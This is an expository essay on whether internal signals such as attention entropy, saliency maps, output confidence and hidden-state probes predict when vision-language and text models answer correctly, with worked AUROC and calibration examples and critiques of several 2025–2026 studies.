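# When internal signals fail to predict whether an AI model is right

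## What it means for a signal to predict correctness

AI models answer far more questions than people can check, so anyone who oversees a model would like a sign, available with each answer, that the answer is reliable. A *signal* is any quantity that someone reads from a model or its output and uses as such a sign. Several signals take little extra computation to obtain, including the probability the model assigns to its own words, the confidence it expresses in its text, a heatmap of the image regions behind the answer, and the strength of some activity inside the model. To test whether a signal predicts correctness, researchers collect many answers, record whether each one was right (a *correctness label*, which has to come from somewhere other than the signal), and check whether the signal was higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones.

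Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, describe a case in which two appealing signals failed together. LLaVA-1.5 is an openly available vision-language model, meaning that it takes a picture and a question and answers in text. It received a picture of three baseball players and had to count them. Its attention, roughly a record of which parts of the picture fed into the answer, gathered in three separate spots. It answered "Four", with a probability of 0.92. An overseer who checked only whether the model had found the players would have been satisfied, and so would one who checked the probability. (Counting the spots would have exposed the error, but that amounts to doing the model's task over again.)

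A model can recognise what is in an image and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked a model where the insect in a photograph was native to. The model answered the East Coast of North America. The insect was a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, and the model confirmed the species when asked. A heatmap centred on the moth would have been equally consistent with the right answer.

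### What there is to read inside a model

A vision-language model divides a picture into a grid of patches, then turns each patch and each word of the question into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, 32 in LLaVA-1.5, revises these lists one layer at a time. The list for one patch or word at one layer is a *hidden state*. An *activation* is the output of a single unit, in effect one number in such a list.

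*Attention* is the step by which a layer moves information between positions. For the position where the next word is due, it sets a weight on every earlier word and patch, and the weights add up to one. Plotted over the picture, they make an attention map. The map depends a good deal on which layer one plots: Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found nearly uniform attention over the picture in the first layer and tight concentration on the relevant region in deeper ones. Anyone who speaks of "the model's attention" has already chosen some layers and averaged over the parallel attention units, or heads, within them. *Attention entropy* sums up how far the weights spread. If $m_s$ is the share of attention on patch $s$, then

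$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s .$$

Attention on a single patch gives an entropy of 0. Even attention over the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5 gives about 6.4.

A *gradient* measures how much an answer's score would change if one number in the input or inside the model changed slightly. Methods such as Grad-CAM use gradients to draw a *saliency map*, a heatmap meant to show which regions of the input mattered most.

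The model's final layer computes a score for each possible next word or, in a classifier, for each category. A standard formula, the softmax, turns those scores into *output probabilities*. The model's *output confidence* is the probability of the answer it gives. This is distinct from *stated confidence*, which the model expresses in its text, as in "I am 90% sure."

### Necessity, explanation and prediction

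People often make three claims about such quantities together. The *necessity* claim is that the model could not produce the answer, or not as well, without a given component. The *explanation* claim is that the component shows what the answer was based on. The *prediction* claim is that its value separates right answers from wrong ones. A heatmap that highlights the right object seems to support all three, which is a large part of its appeal.

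Necessity, explanation and prediction each need a different test. Researchers test necessity with an *intervention*, changing or removing part of the computation and watching the output. Testing an explanation also takes controls, to show that the part works as proposed. Testing prediction requires only correctness labels, with no intervention. An overseer relies on prediction when deciding whether to accept an answer. A person needs eyes to read a clock, and their gaze may show which clock they read, but neither fact shows whether they read the time correctly.

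Vision-language models can rely on the image patches they attend to most, even when attention doesn't predict whether their answers are correct. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches that drew the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 in PaliGemma, both small open models. This shows that the models used those patches. But across 3,090 answers, the correlation between attention entropy and correctness was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024). Sharp focus was about as common in wrong answers as in right ones. In one example, the model's attention is tightly focused on a dog, but the model gets the dog's collar wrong.

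More surprisingly, a signal can explain a model's score exactly without predicting whether the model is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) studied a network whose final step averages evidence over the image. For that design, the map from which Grad-CAM derives is an exact breakdown of the score, because its sum over all locations is proportional to the disease score minus a constant. But in pairs of one correct and one wrong positive finding from the training hospital, the map was more concentrated on the chest for the correct finding only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a confident false alarm also comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence lies in the chest too.

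In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that read pages of text as images. In the middle and late layers, attention rose sharply on the sentences that held the answer, even when the model then answered wrongly. Attention differed modestly between right and wrong answers. To test whether those sentences mattered, the researchers printed them at one and a half times the normal size and asked one model the same 1,000 questions again. This turned 21.9% of all answers from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. When the model answered wrongly, it had often attended to the right sentences but failed to use them correctly.

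Showing that a component is necessary for the right answer does not guarantee an explanation of what it does either. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) identified five attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B that mattered for arithmetic with clock times. Removing them made the right answer less than a sixth as probable. A simple classifier could read the kind of task from their output, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But that head carried general context rather than the instruction "add". Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation.

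An attention map can fail as an explanation because the inputs that draw the most attention may not be the ones that most affect the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that in a model trained on a number-theory problem, the inputs for the primes 11 and 13 drew the most attention. Swapping internal values from one run into another showed that the input for 31 had the largest effect, although it drew almost no attention, and that 11 was not among the ten inputs with the largest effects.

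Conversely, a signal may predict correctness, at least a little, while the model hardly uses it, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a model's hidden states, to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. When applied to other models, the probes were right 66% of the time. Removing the information they relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions. Such a signal can still be useful to an overseer.

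### Putting a number on prediction

A poor correctness label can make a poor signal look excellent. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared marking answers to factual questions by word overlap with a reference answer and by a second language model's judgment. Human annotators agreed with the second model far more often. One signal, based on the probability a Mistral model assigned to its own wording, had an AUROC of 0.852 under word overlap but only 0.584 under the second model's labels. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

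The simplest measure is the ordinary correlation between the signal and a label that is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Statisticians call this special case the point-biserial correlation:

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the signal's averages on right and wrong answers, $s$ is its standard deviation over all answers, and $p$ is the share of answers that are right. If the two averages are equal, the correlation is zero.

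*Discrimination* is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score. Ties count as half.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. The six right ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on some signal, and the four wrong ones score 0.95, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs.

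| Score of the right answer | Wrong answers that score lower | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 of 24 |

AUROC is 12/24, or 0.50. The signal averages 0.55 on right answers and 0.54 on wrong ones, and $r$ is about 0.02. Yet a presentation could make the signal look flawless by showing only four of these answers, the right ones at 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones at 0.4 and 0.1, because all four pairs are in order. Choosing the wrong answers at 0.95 and 0.7 and the right ones at 0.3 and 0.2 would put every pair in the wrong order. Neither selection requires inventing data, which is why a few attractive heatmaps are such weak evidence about a method.

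A low AUROC has a limited meaning too. It shows that a higher score doesn't reliably indicate a correct answer, but the scores could still predict correctness in another way. In the example, the highest and lowest scores both belong to wrong answers. With ten answers that is probably luck, but a similar tendency across thousands of answers could be a real pattern that AUROC would miss.

*Calibration*, a separate property, is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. Its example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with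 an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, because the ranking is the same, but even a patient at extreme risk would then seem safe. A signal can also be calibrated without discriminating. If it gives 0.6 to each of the ten answers above, it matches the share that are right but does not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Overseers often want a signal so that they can accept an answer when the signal is high and otherwise abstain or call a person. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the model still answers under this rule. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) defines the *selective gain* as the accuracy on the answers one keeps minus the accuracy on all of them. In the example, three of the five answers in the top half by score are right. That is 60%, the same as for the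 whole set, so the gain is zero. The gain depends only on how the signal ranks the answers, so a badly calibrated signal can still produce a good gain. Van Calster and colleagues stress that no AUROC, however high, makes a signal useful by itself, because usefulness also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the number of false alarms depends on how common errors are.

### Why a signal needs a baseline

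A *baseline* is the result that a simpler method, or one that needs less compute, achieves on the same answers. The simplest baseline is guessing, but the score depends on how the guesses are made. Usama and Chang's probes scored 66%, about three points above the 62.9% that always guessing the more common outcome would have scored. The margin is eleven points when the baseline is the 55% that the probes reached with shuffled labels.

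The next baseline up is output confidence, which requires no extra computation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the probability of the predicted class as the baseline score. It also reported the average of this probability on wrong predictions, to show how misleading the probability is on its own.

Answer length is an even cruder signal, but a strong one. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple length statistics could match or beat far more elaborate error detectors. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, collected 15,408 descriptions and diagnoses of chest X-rays from six models. Answers with false or missing findings averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without them, and the correlation between length and error was 0.472. Part of this must come from the questions, because requests for a diagnosis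 drew long answers that nearly always contained some fault, while yes-or-no questions drew short answers that were much less likely to be wrong. This is a reason to doubt that length itself causes the errors. It is an equally good reason to include length in the comparison, since an internal signal that takes more compute may be picking up the same difference between questions.

An overseer should want to know a signal's *added value*, which is how much it helps to spot errors beyond the simpler signals already available. In the X-ray study, 56.6% of the classifier's positive findings at two hospitals in Hanoi were false. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest, the share fell to 50.3%. When they instead kept the half on which the classifier's own score was furthest above its decision threshold, it fell to 42.1%. This comparison weakens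 the case for heatmaps, because a score the classifier already produced removed more of the false findings.

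## Sharp attention in vision-language models, and attention measures that do better

The debate over what attention shows began with much smaller, text-only models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, with a single attention step that sets how much each word counts. If attention explained a prediction, the words with the most attention should affect the output most, and a different pattern of attention should change the prediction. Neither expectation held up well. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the output, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset (1 means the same word order, 0 means no relation). It was also easy to find different attention patterns that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review,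 attention fell mainly on the word "waste", but a very different pattern centred on "was" gave the same score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had searched for these substitute weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one. To test whether the original weights were useful, they fixed them inside a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. This network's F1 score (a measure of classification quality, at most 1) for recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend elsewhere, and 0.404 with equal weights. On a similar task about anaemia, though, weights from a network trained to attend elsewhere did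 as well as the originals.

Both papers are about what a prediction was based on. Whichever side is right, the debate doesn't settle whether attention differs between right and wrong predictions, which is what matters to someone who trusts an answer because its attention map looks sharp.

### Measuring how sharp a map is

Mann and colleagues called this kind of trust the Attention-Confidence Assumption and tested it on three open vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL each have 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and PaliGemma has 3 billion, so all three are small by current standards.

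For each answer the researchers recorded $A^{(l,h)}_{t,s}$, the attention from answer word $t$ to image patch $s$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. They averaged over the $H$ heads and $T$ answer words to get one map per layer,

$$m^{(l)}_s = \frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} A^{(l,h)}_{t,s},$$

and rescaled it so that the weights on the patches add up to one. The *spatial entropy* of a layer is the attention entropy of this map.

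Entropy takes no account of where the patches lie, so the team added a *cluster count*. They kept the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, marked them on the picture's grid and counted the separate groups, treating patches that share an edge as one group. If there are $K_{\text{tot}}$ groups, the cluster count is

$$C_k = K_{\text{tot}} - 1 ,$$

so a single unbroken spot scores 0.

If sharp attention were a good sign, both measures would correlate negatively with correctness. The correlation for the cluster count was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036), even closer to zero than the correlation for entropy. Both intervals exclude any effect of useful size. Even at −0.047, the most negative end of the entropy interval, a normally distributed signal would have an AUROC of only about 0.53. Counting clusters with a different algorithm changed the correlations by about 0.01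 at most.

Two summary numbers may lose information that a better summary would keep. The researchers tried several ways to find it. They selected the heads with the most direct influence on the output and looked for the combination of attention features that best accounted for correctness. That combination explained 0.8% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA, 0.7% for Qwen2-VL and 8.0% for PaliGemma. The researchers treat all three as near zero, but 8.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which is not negligible. However, it is also the best of several results, and picking the best inflates it, so PaliGemma's figure needs to be replicated on new questions before anyone relies on it.

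Next they trained a classifier built from decision trees to predict correctness from 11 features of the attention maps, including entropy, fragmentation and peakiness. It was right 52% to 55% of the time, where guessing on balanced labels gives 50%. Finally they trained a neural network on LLaVA's complete maps, which contain 18,432 numbers per answer (576 patches in each of 32 layers). It reached an AUROC of 0.725.

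So attention does contain information about correctness. The 11 features describe only the shape of a map, while the network could also use where on the picture the attention fell and how that changed from layer to layer. It combined 18,432 numbers using learned weights, which a person can't do by looking at a heatmap.

### Is the null result an effect of pooling?

The correlations come from 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 are from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture, and 90 are open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench. The team built the other 2,000, half about counting and half about spatial relations. A good attention map may look different for different kinds of question.

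The picture of three baseball players, which LLaVA counted as four, shows the problem. Attention formed three separate spots, so $C_k$ was 2, and by the logic of the test this counts as fragmented attention. But three spots are exactly what one would hope for when there are three players. On a counting question the ideal cluster count depends on the true answer, and a thousand such questions can only blur any relation between few clusters and correctness. (Repeated sampling was more revealing than the output probability, because LLaVA then wavered between "Four" and "Three".)

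When the researchers went through individual LLaVA answers, they found that about 15% of the wrong ones had sharp attention on the relevant object. In one case the model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair. About 22% of the right answers had scattered attention, with an entropy above 4.5. Most of these were answers to questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", for which the general look of the picture is enough. The researchers suggest that these two patterns explain the near-zero correlation between sharpness and correctness.

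If that is right, the pooled figure could hide a usable signal. Suppose that half of all maps are sharp. On questions about objects, the model is right 80% of the time with a sharp map and 60% with a diffuse one, and on questions about scenes the figures are reversed. The correlation between sharpness and correctness is then 0.22 for objects and -0.22 for scenes. If equal numbers of both kinds of question are pooled, the correlation is zero, because the model is right 70% of the time whether the map is sharp or diffuse. An overseer who knew the kind of question could still use sharpness to help predict whether the model is right.

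POPE has only one kind of question, so pooling does not explain the attention measures' AUROCs there, which were 0.503, 0.505 and 0.501 for the three models. There are no separate figures for counting, spatial relations or open-ended questions, so an effect within those tasks remains possible.

It is also unclear which models' answers went into the pooled figure. Three models answering 3,090 items would give 9,270 answers, but the width of the intervals fits 3,090. Nor is it clear how the separate entropies for each layer were reduced to one number per answer, which could matter because attention maps differ so much between layers.

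### Signals on the same questions

Mann and colleagues compared attention with several other quantities on POPE, using the same correctness labels throughout. The table gives AUROCs.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.502 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
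| Truth margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Probe on the hidden states of the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Probe on the hidden states of the last five layers | 0.957 | 0.752 | 0.970 |
| Self-consistency over ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. It takes ten times the computation of the measures in the other rows, which need a single run of the model.

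The truth margin does not belong in a list of signals. To compute it, one takes the hidden state at some layer $l$ and works out the score $z_l(y)$ that each possible next word $y$ would get if the model stopped there. With $y^\star$ as the right answer, the margin is

$$\Delta M_l = z_l(y^\star) - \max_{y \neq y^\star} z_l(y).$$

Computing the margin requires the correct answer $y^\star$, so an overseer can't use it to check the model on a question whose answer is unknown. At the last layer, a positive margin means only that the model's highest-scoring word is the correct one. The margin is still useful for research because it shows the depth at which the correct word starts to outscore the alternatives (around layer 21 in LLaVA).

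Output confidence's weak performance here seems to be partly due to POPE. On VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about photographs, PaliGemma's output confidence had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.795 for the hidden-state probe. Output confidence also did better on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in a picture, with 0.859 against 0.806.

The probe's 0.956 and 0.971 are the most striking numbers in the table, but they are based on few wrong answers. The test set was a fifth of the data, or 200 POPE questions. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of POPE correctly, so the test set would contain about 25 wrong answers.

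The yes-or-no format raises another doubt, because a hidden state near the output contains the answer that the model is about to give. If the model errs mostly by reporting objects that are not there, a probe can beat chance just by telling "yes" from "no". If the true answer is "yes" for half the questions and every error is a false "yes", then all wrong answers are "yes", while slightly under half of the right answers are "no". A score that only separates the two words ranks every right "no" above every wrong answer and ties every right "yes" with every wrong answer, which gives an AUROC just under 0.75. No other mix of errors gives a higher AUROC. The shortcut could therefore account for PaliGemma's 0.738, but it cannot by itself produce 0.956 or 0.971. Computing the AUROC separately among "yes" answers and among "no" answers would rule it out, but the paper reports no such split.

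It is also unclear which probe reached 0.956. A linear probe on LLaVA's last hidden state reached only 0.620, less than the network trained on attention maps. The difference would have to come from the choice of layer. But the authors recommend layer 31 for LLaVA, which is the last layer, because their tables number the 32 layers from 0.

The paper's main example for the probe is a photograph of a dog in a red collar on a surfboard. Asked whether the dog is wearing a collar, PaliGemma answered "No". Its attention formed a single cluster with an entropy of 0.321, among the lowest 15% in the dataset and about as concentrated as an even spread over 1.4 patches. A sharpness rule would have accepted this answer, while the hidden-state probe flagged it. The example is good evidence against relying on sharpness, but it does little to support the probe because PaliGemma gave "No" a probability of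 only 0.546. That is close to a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so an overseer who checked only output confidence would also have stopped the answer.

### Two versions of the study

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiments and is dated June, a month after the first version. The two versions report identical correlations and intervals for attention but different probe results.

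In the June version, the probe's AUROCs on LLaVA-Bench are 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971, the same as on POPE to three decimals for all three models. LLaVA-Bench has 90 open-ended questions, and a fifth of them is 18. Three exact matches between such different tests are hard to explain except as a copying error, especially since the May version has 0.834 for PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench. It is safer to disregard the June figures for LLaVA-Bench.

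The experiments on single neurons (individual numbers in a hidden state) also need careful reading. A figure caption in the May version says that disabling single neurons in LLaVA lowered accuracy by 30.1% on average, which must be wrong. The table it refers to shows a change of exactly zero for the one neuron listed, number 1512, and the text gives a change of at most half a point for any of the five strongest neurons.

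Disabling those five neurons together lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, a net loss of four answers. On questions about identifying objects, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%, and this 8.3-point drop reappears in the paper's advice on how to build monitors. But 91.7% could be 11 right answers out of 12 or 44 out of 48, so the drop is probably between one and four answers. Disabling five random neurons changed nothing. For PaliGemma, the tables list an accuracy of 96.3% on 100 questions, which no whole number of right answers can produce. For Qwen2-VL, the May version of the paper lists 60% accuracy after skipping one processing step in a layer, and the June version lists 65%, yet both describe the result as a 5-point gain over 55%.

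These mistakes weaken the claim that LLaVA's reliability is concentrated in a small, fragile set of neurons, but they don't affect the attention result, which does not depend on those neurons.

### Attention to the right place, and a wrong answer

A defender of attention maps might object that the study tested the wrong property, because sharpness doesn't measure where the attention falls. Attention focused tightly on the wrong object should inspire no confidence in the answer, but attention on the right object might.

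In 2025, Liu and colleagues used pictures and questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer, and compared the attention on image patches inside and outside the boxes. In the deeper layers, the evidence drew far more attention, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some models attended to the evidence but refused to answer, and others gave half of the answer. One made up a "nano receiver" after attending to the brand name Logitech, presumably because the two often occur together in its training text. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but not believing". They did not calculate how well the remaining difference in attention would rank right answers above wrong ones, so attention to the right place might still have some predictive value.

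If the evidence is there and the model underuses it, making it more conspicuous should help. The team built a procedure for this that works without any further training:

1. On about 100 pictures with boxes, find the tenth of the layers whose attention best picks out the boxed patches.
2. For a new picture, average the attention of those layers into one map.
3. Wherever a patch has more than ten times the weight of every neighbour, replace its weight by the neighbours' average, because such isolated peaks are usually noise.
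4. Smooth the map and darken the picture where attention is low. A patch with full weight keeps its brightness, and a patch with none loses half.
5. Ask the model the question again, with the altered picture.

The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models and four benchmarks, most of which test reading text in documents and photographs. Simply prompting the models to attend to the visual evidence changed that share by less than one percentage point.

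The average is only partly evidence about the models' own attention, because the researchers used attention maps from another model, Qwen2.5-VL, for four of the eight models. They could not extract those four models' own attention without running into memory problems. The largest gain, 11.1 points for the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, came from these substitute maps, so it shows that better pictures help LLaVA-NeXT but not what its own attention had found. The four models that used their own attention still gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points, so the main conclusion holds.

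This fits the masking test by Mann and colleagues, in which hiding the most-attended patches lowered accuracy. (They report no comparison with hiding as many random patches, which would show how much of the loss is due to attention having selected those patches.) The gain from brightening what a model attends to and the loss from hiding it both concern whether the model needs that part of the image. Liu and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 for how well their attention maps separate evidence patches from other patches within a picture. These figures don't measure how well attention predicts correct answers, so they don't conflict with the other study, which found that attention did not predict them.

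### Attention measures that work in text models

The case against attention would be simpler if it failed everywhere. In text models, several recent measures of attention do predict correctness, sometimes well.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, start from how training changes attention. A head computes a raw score for each earlier word and turns the scores into weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with the softmax formula. How strongly the weights react to small changes in the scores follows from a table of derivatives, the Jacobian, which for the softmax is $J = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$. The sum of its diagonal is a convenient summary:

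$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

A head with all its weight on one word scores 0, and further training would hardly change it. A head that spreads its weight evenly over ten words scores 0.9. The score is thus another measure of spread, and it rises and falls with a close relative of the usual entropy. The paper's hypothesis is that correct answers draw on associations that training has already settled, so wrong answers should come with more diffuse attention. The paper tests the first half of this hypothesis on successive snapshots of a small model during training. The score fell further on trivia questions that the model had just learned than on the others, but only by about 0.0035.

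Their signal, HeadEntropy, is the average of this score over words and over all heads, with the sign reversed. It needs no correctness labels, and its direction was fixed in advance. Its mean AUROC over five models and five benchmarks was 0.736, the best of the seven label-free signals compared. Its performance differs greatly between models, as a comparison with the entropy of the output probabilities shows.

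| Model | HeadEntropy | Entropy of the output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

On Llama, HeadEntropy is barely better than chance and the simpler signal works. Ostmeier and colleagues point out that Llama is the only one of the five models that does not write out its reasoning before it answers, but they leave the reason for the failure open. Text length is a plausible explanation. An even spread over 100 words scores 0.99 instead of 0.9, so longer text can raise the score by itself, and models that reason in writing may well write more when a question is hard. Among the three benchmarks for which the paper lists reasoning length, HeadEntropy did best on the one with the longest reasoning, a set of medical exam questions (0.806). Length was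 not among the nine baselines, so part of the 0.736 may simply reflect how much the models wrote.

Training a classifier on the individual head scores raised the AUROC to 0.867 when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. On a different benchmark, the AUROC was about 0.74, the same as for the plain average. A probe on hidden states reached 0.868 on the benchmark it was trained on, but its result on a different benchmark is uncertain because the paper's main text gives 0.739 and its appendix gives 0.62.

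van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head departs from perfectly even attention. If the head can attend to $T$ words and its weights have entropy $H(P)$, the departure is

$$D = \log T - H(P).$$

This measure reverses entropy, so more concentrated attention scores higher, and it adjusts for length using $\log T$, the entropy of even attention over $T$ words. A simple classifier, trained on correctness labels, then combines the values from all heads and discards those that do not help. Across three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.767 to 0.945.

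Surprisingly, wrong answers in van Dijk's data had more moments of extremely concentrated attention than right ones. The difference lay mostly in the top few percent of values, and most of these moments fell on names. For HeadEntropy, diffuse attention is the warning sign. The two findings can both be true, since HeadEntropy uses an average over all heads and van Dijk's result concerns rare peaks, but together they largely undermine the idea that sharp attention is in itself a good sign.

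The classifier also found no special heads for reliability. It selected no single head on all four benchmarks, and no head position recurred across all three models. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads in one model, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, which suggests that many heads contain overlapping information. Some of that information concerns the question more than the answer. Attention over the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for attention over the answer. A signal that mainly picks out hard questions still helps an overseer, but it cannot tell which answers to those questions are correct. The length of the generated text is also somewhat predictive. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.36 for length and dismisses it as a weak reverse relation, but scoring shorter text higher gives 0.64.

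A third measure is how attention changes during an answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention entropy word by word in one 7-billion-parameter text model, Qwen2.5, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Average entropy often failed to separate right from wrong answers, much as in the image study, but entropy fluctuated more within wrong answers. On science questions, the fluctuation was larger in a random wrong answer than in a random right one about 71% of the time in a lower layer, 73% in an upper layer and 57% in the middle layer, where the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages are AUROCs converted from the paper's effect sizes. The researchers sampled every answer at 101 evenly spaced points to make long and short answers comparable. This does not entirely remove the influence of length, because the number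 of words available to attend to grows more over a long answer.

### Why the visible map loses the signal

Mann and colleagues attribute the failure of sharpness to what they call symbolic detachment. In LLaVA, entropy falls steeply at layer 2 and then hardly changes for some 28 layers, while the hidden states of the image patches also stay nearly constant until the last few layers. They argue that by the time the model produces a word, the attention map reflects only what happened much earlier. This may explain the failure in LLaVA, but it cannot be the general reason, because they found no such pattern in PaliGemma, where sharpness was equally useless.

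A more general reason is the averaging. The image study averaged the heads, of which LLaVA has 32 in every layer, and then computed the entropy of the result, whereas the measures of Ostmeier and colleagues and van Dijk start from each head separately. Averaging first mixes up how focused the heads are with how much their attention overlaps. Suppose two heads each put all their weight on a single patch, so that each has an entropy of 0. If both use the same patch, the averaged map also has an entropy of 0. If they use different patches, the averaged map splits its weight equally between the two and its entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, although each head is as sharp as before.

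Averaging across heads also cancels opposite tendencies. If one head is sharper on right answers and another is sharper on wrong ones, their mean sharpness may be the same for both. A classifier trained on labels can recover the difference by giving one head a positive weight and the other a negative weight. This is probably a large part of what training adds, and it would explain why the gain shrinks on new material, where the same heads may behave differently.

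The image study also discarded the picture's share of the attention when it rescaled each map to add up to one over the patches. A model divides its attention between the picture and the words, but a rescaled map looks the same whether the picture received half of the attention or a fiftieth. The text measures keep the full distribution over everything the model can attend to.

None of these explanations has been tested directly on images, because none of these studies computed entropy for each head separately in the vision-language models where the averaged map failed. The closest to a direct test is the network trained on LLaVA's complete maps, which had an AUROC of 0.725 on questions where the entropy of the same maps had 0.504, but those maps had already been averaged over heads.

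## Heatmaps that look right: the randomization test and user studies

Before vision-language models became common, most research on heatmaps concerned image classifiers, and the usual heatmap was a saliency map made from gradients. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the gradient of the predicted category's score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrated it with a model that has only two inputs:

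$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 .$$

A small change in $x_1$ changes the output by $w_1$ times as much, so the gradient for $x_1$ is $w_1$. Likewise, the gradient for $x_2$ is $w_2$, and the map is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$. If the weights are 3 and −1, the output is three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second, and raising the second input lowers the output. The map is the same for every input in this model, but in a deep network it varies with the picture, and software computes it by working backwards, layer by layer, from the score to the pixels.

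### Why an outline persuades

When a classifier labels a photograph "bird", a saliency map that crisply outlines the bird looks right to a viewer who already knows where the bird is. But an outline can come from the photograph alone, so it doesn't prove that the classifier found the bird. Adebayo and colleagues compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no classifier and no training data, so it can't reveal why a classifier chose a category. Its output still looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

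They also worked out why gradients can trace edges, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The filter slides over the picture, each unit keeps its result if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and the network adds everything up to a score $S$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform region, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge some are on and others off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. This happens even if the filter's weights are random.

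### The randomization test

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Compute the map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map for the same picture again.
3. Continue down through the network until no learned weights remain.
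4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They also randomized single layers while leaving all the others trained, with similar results.

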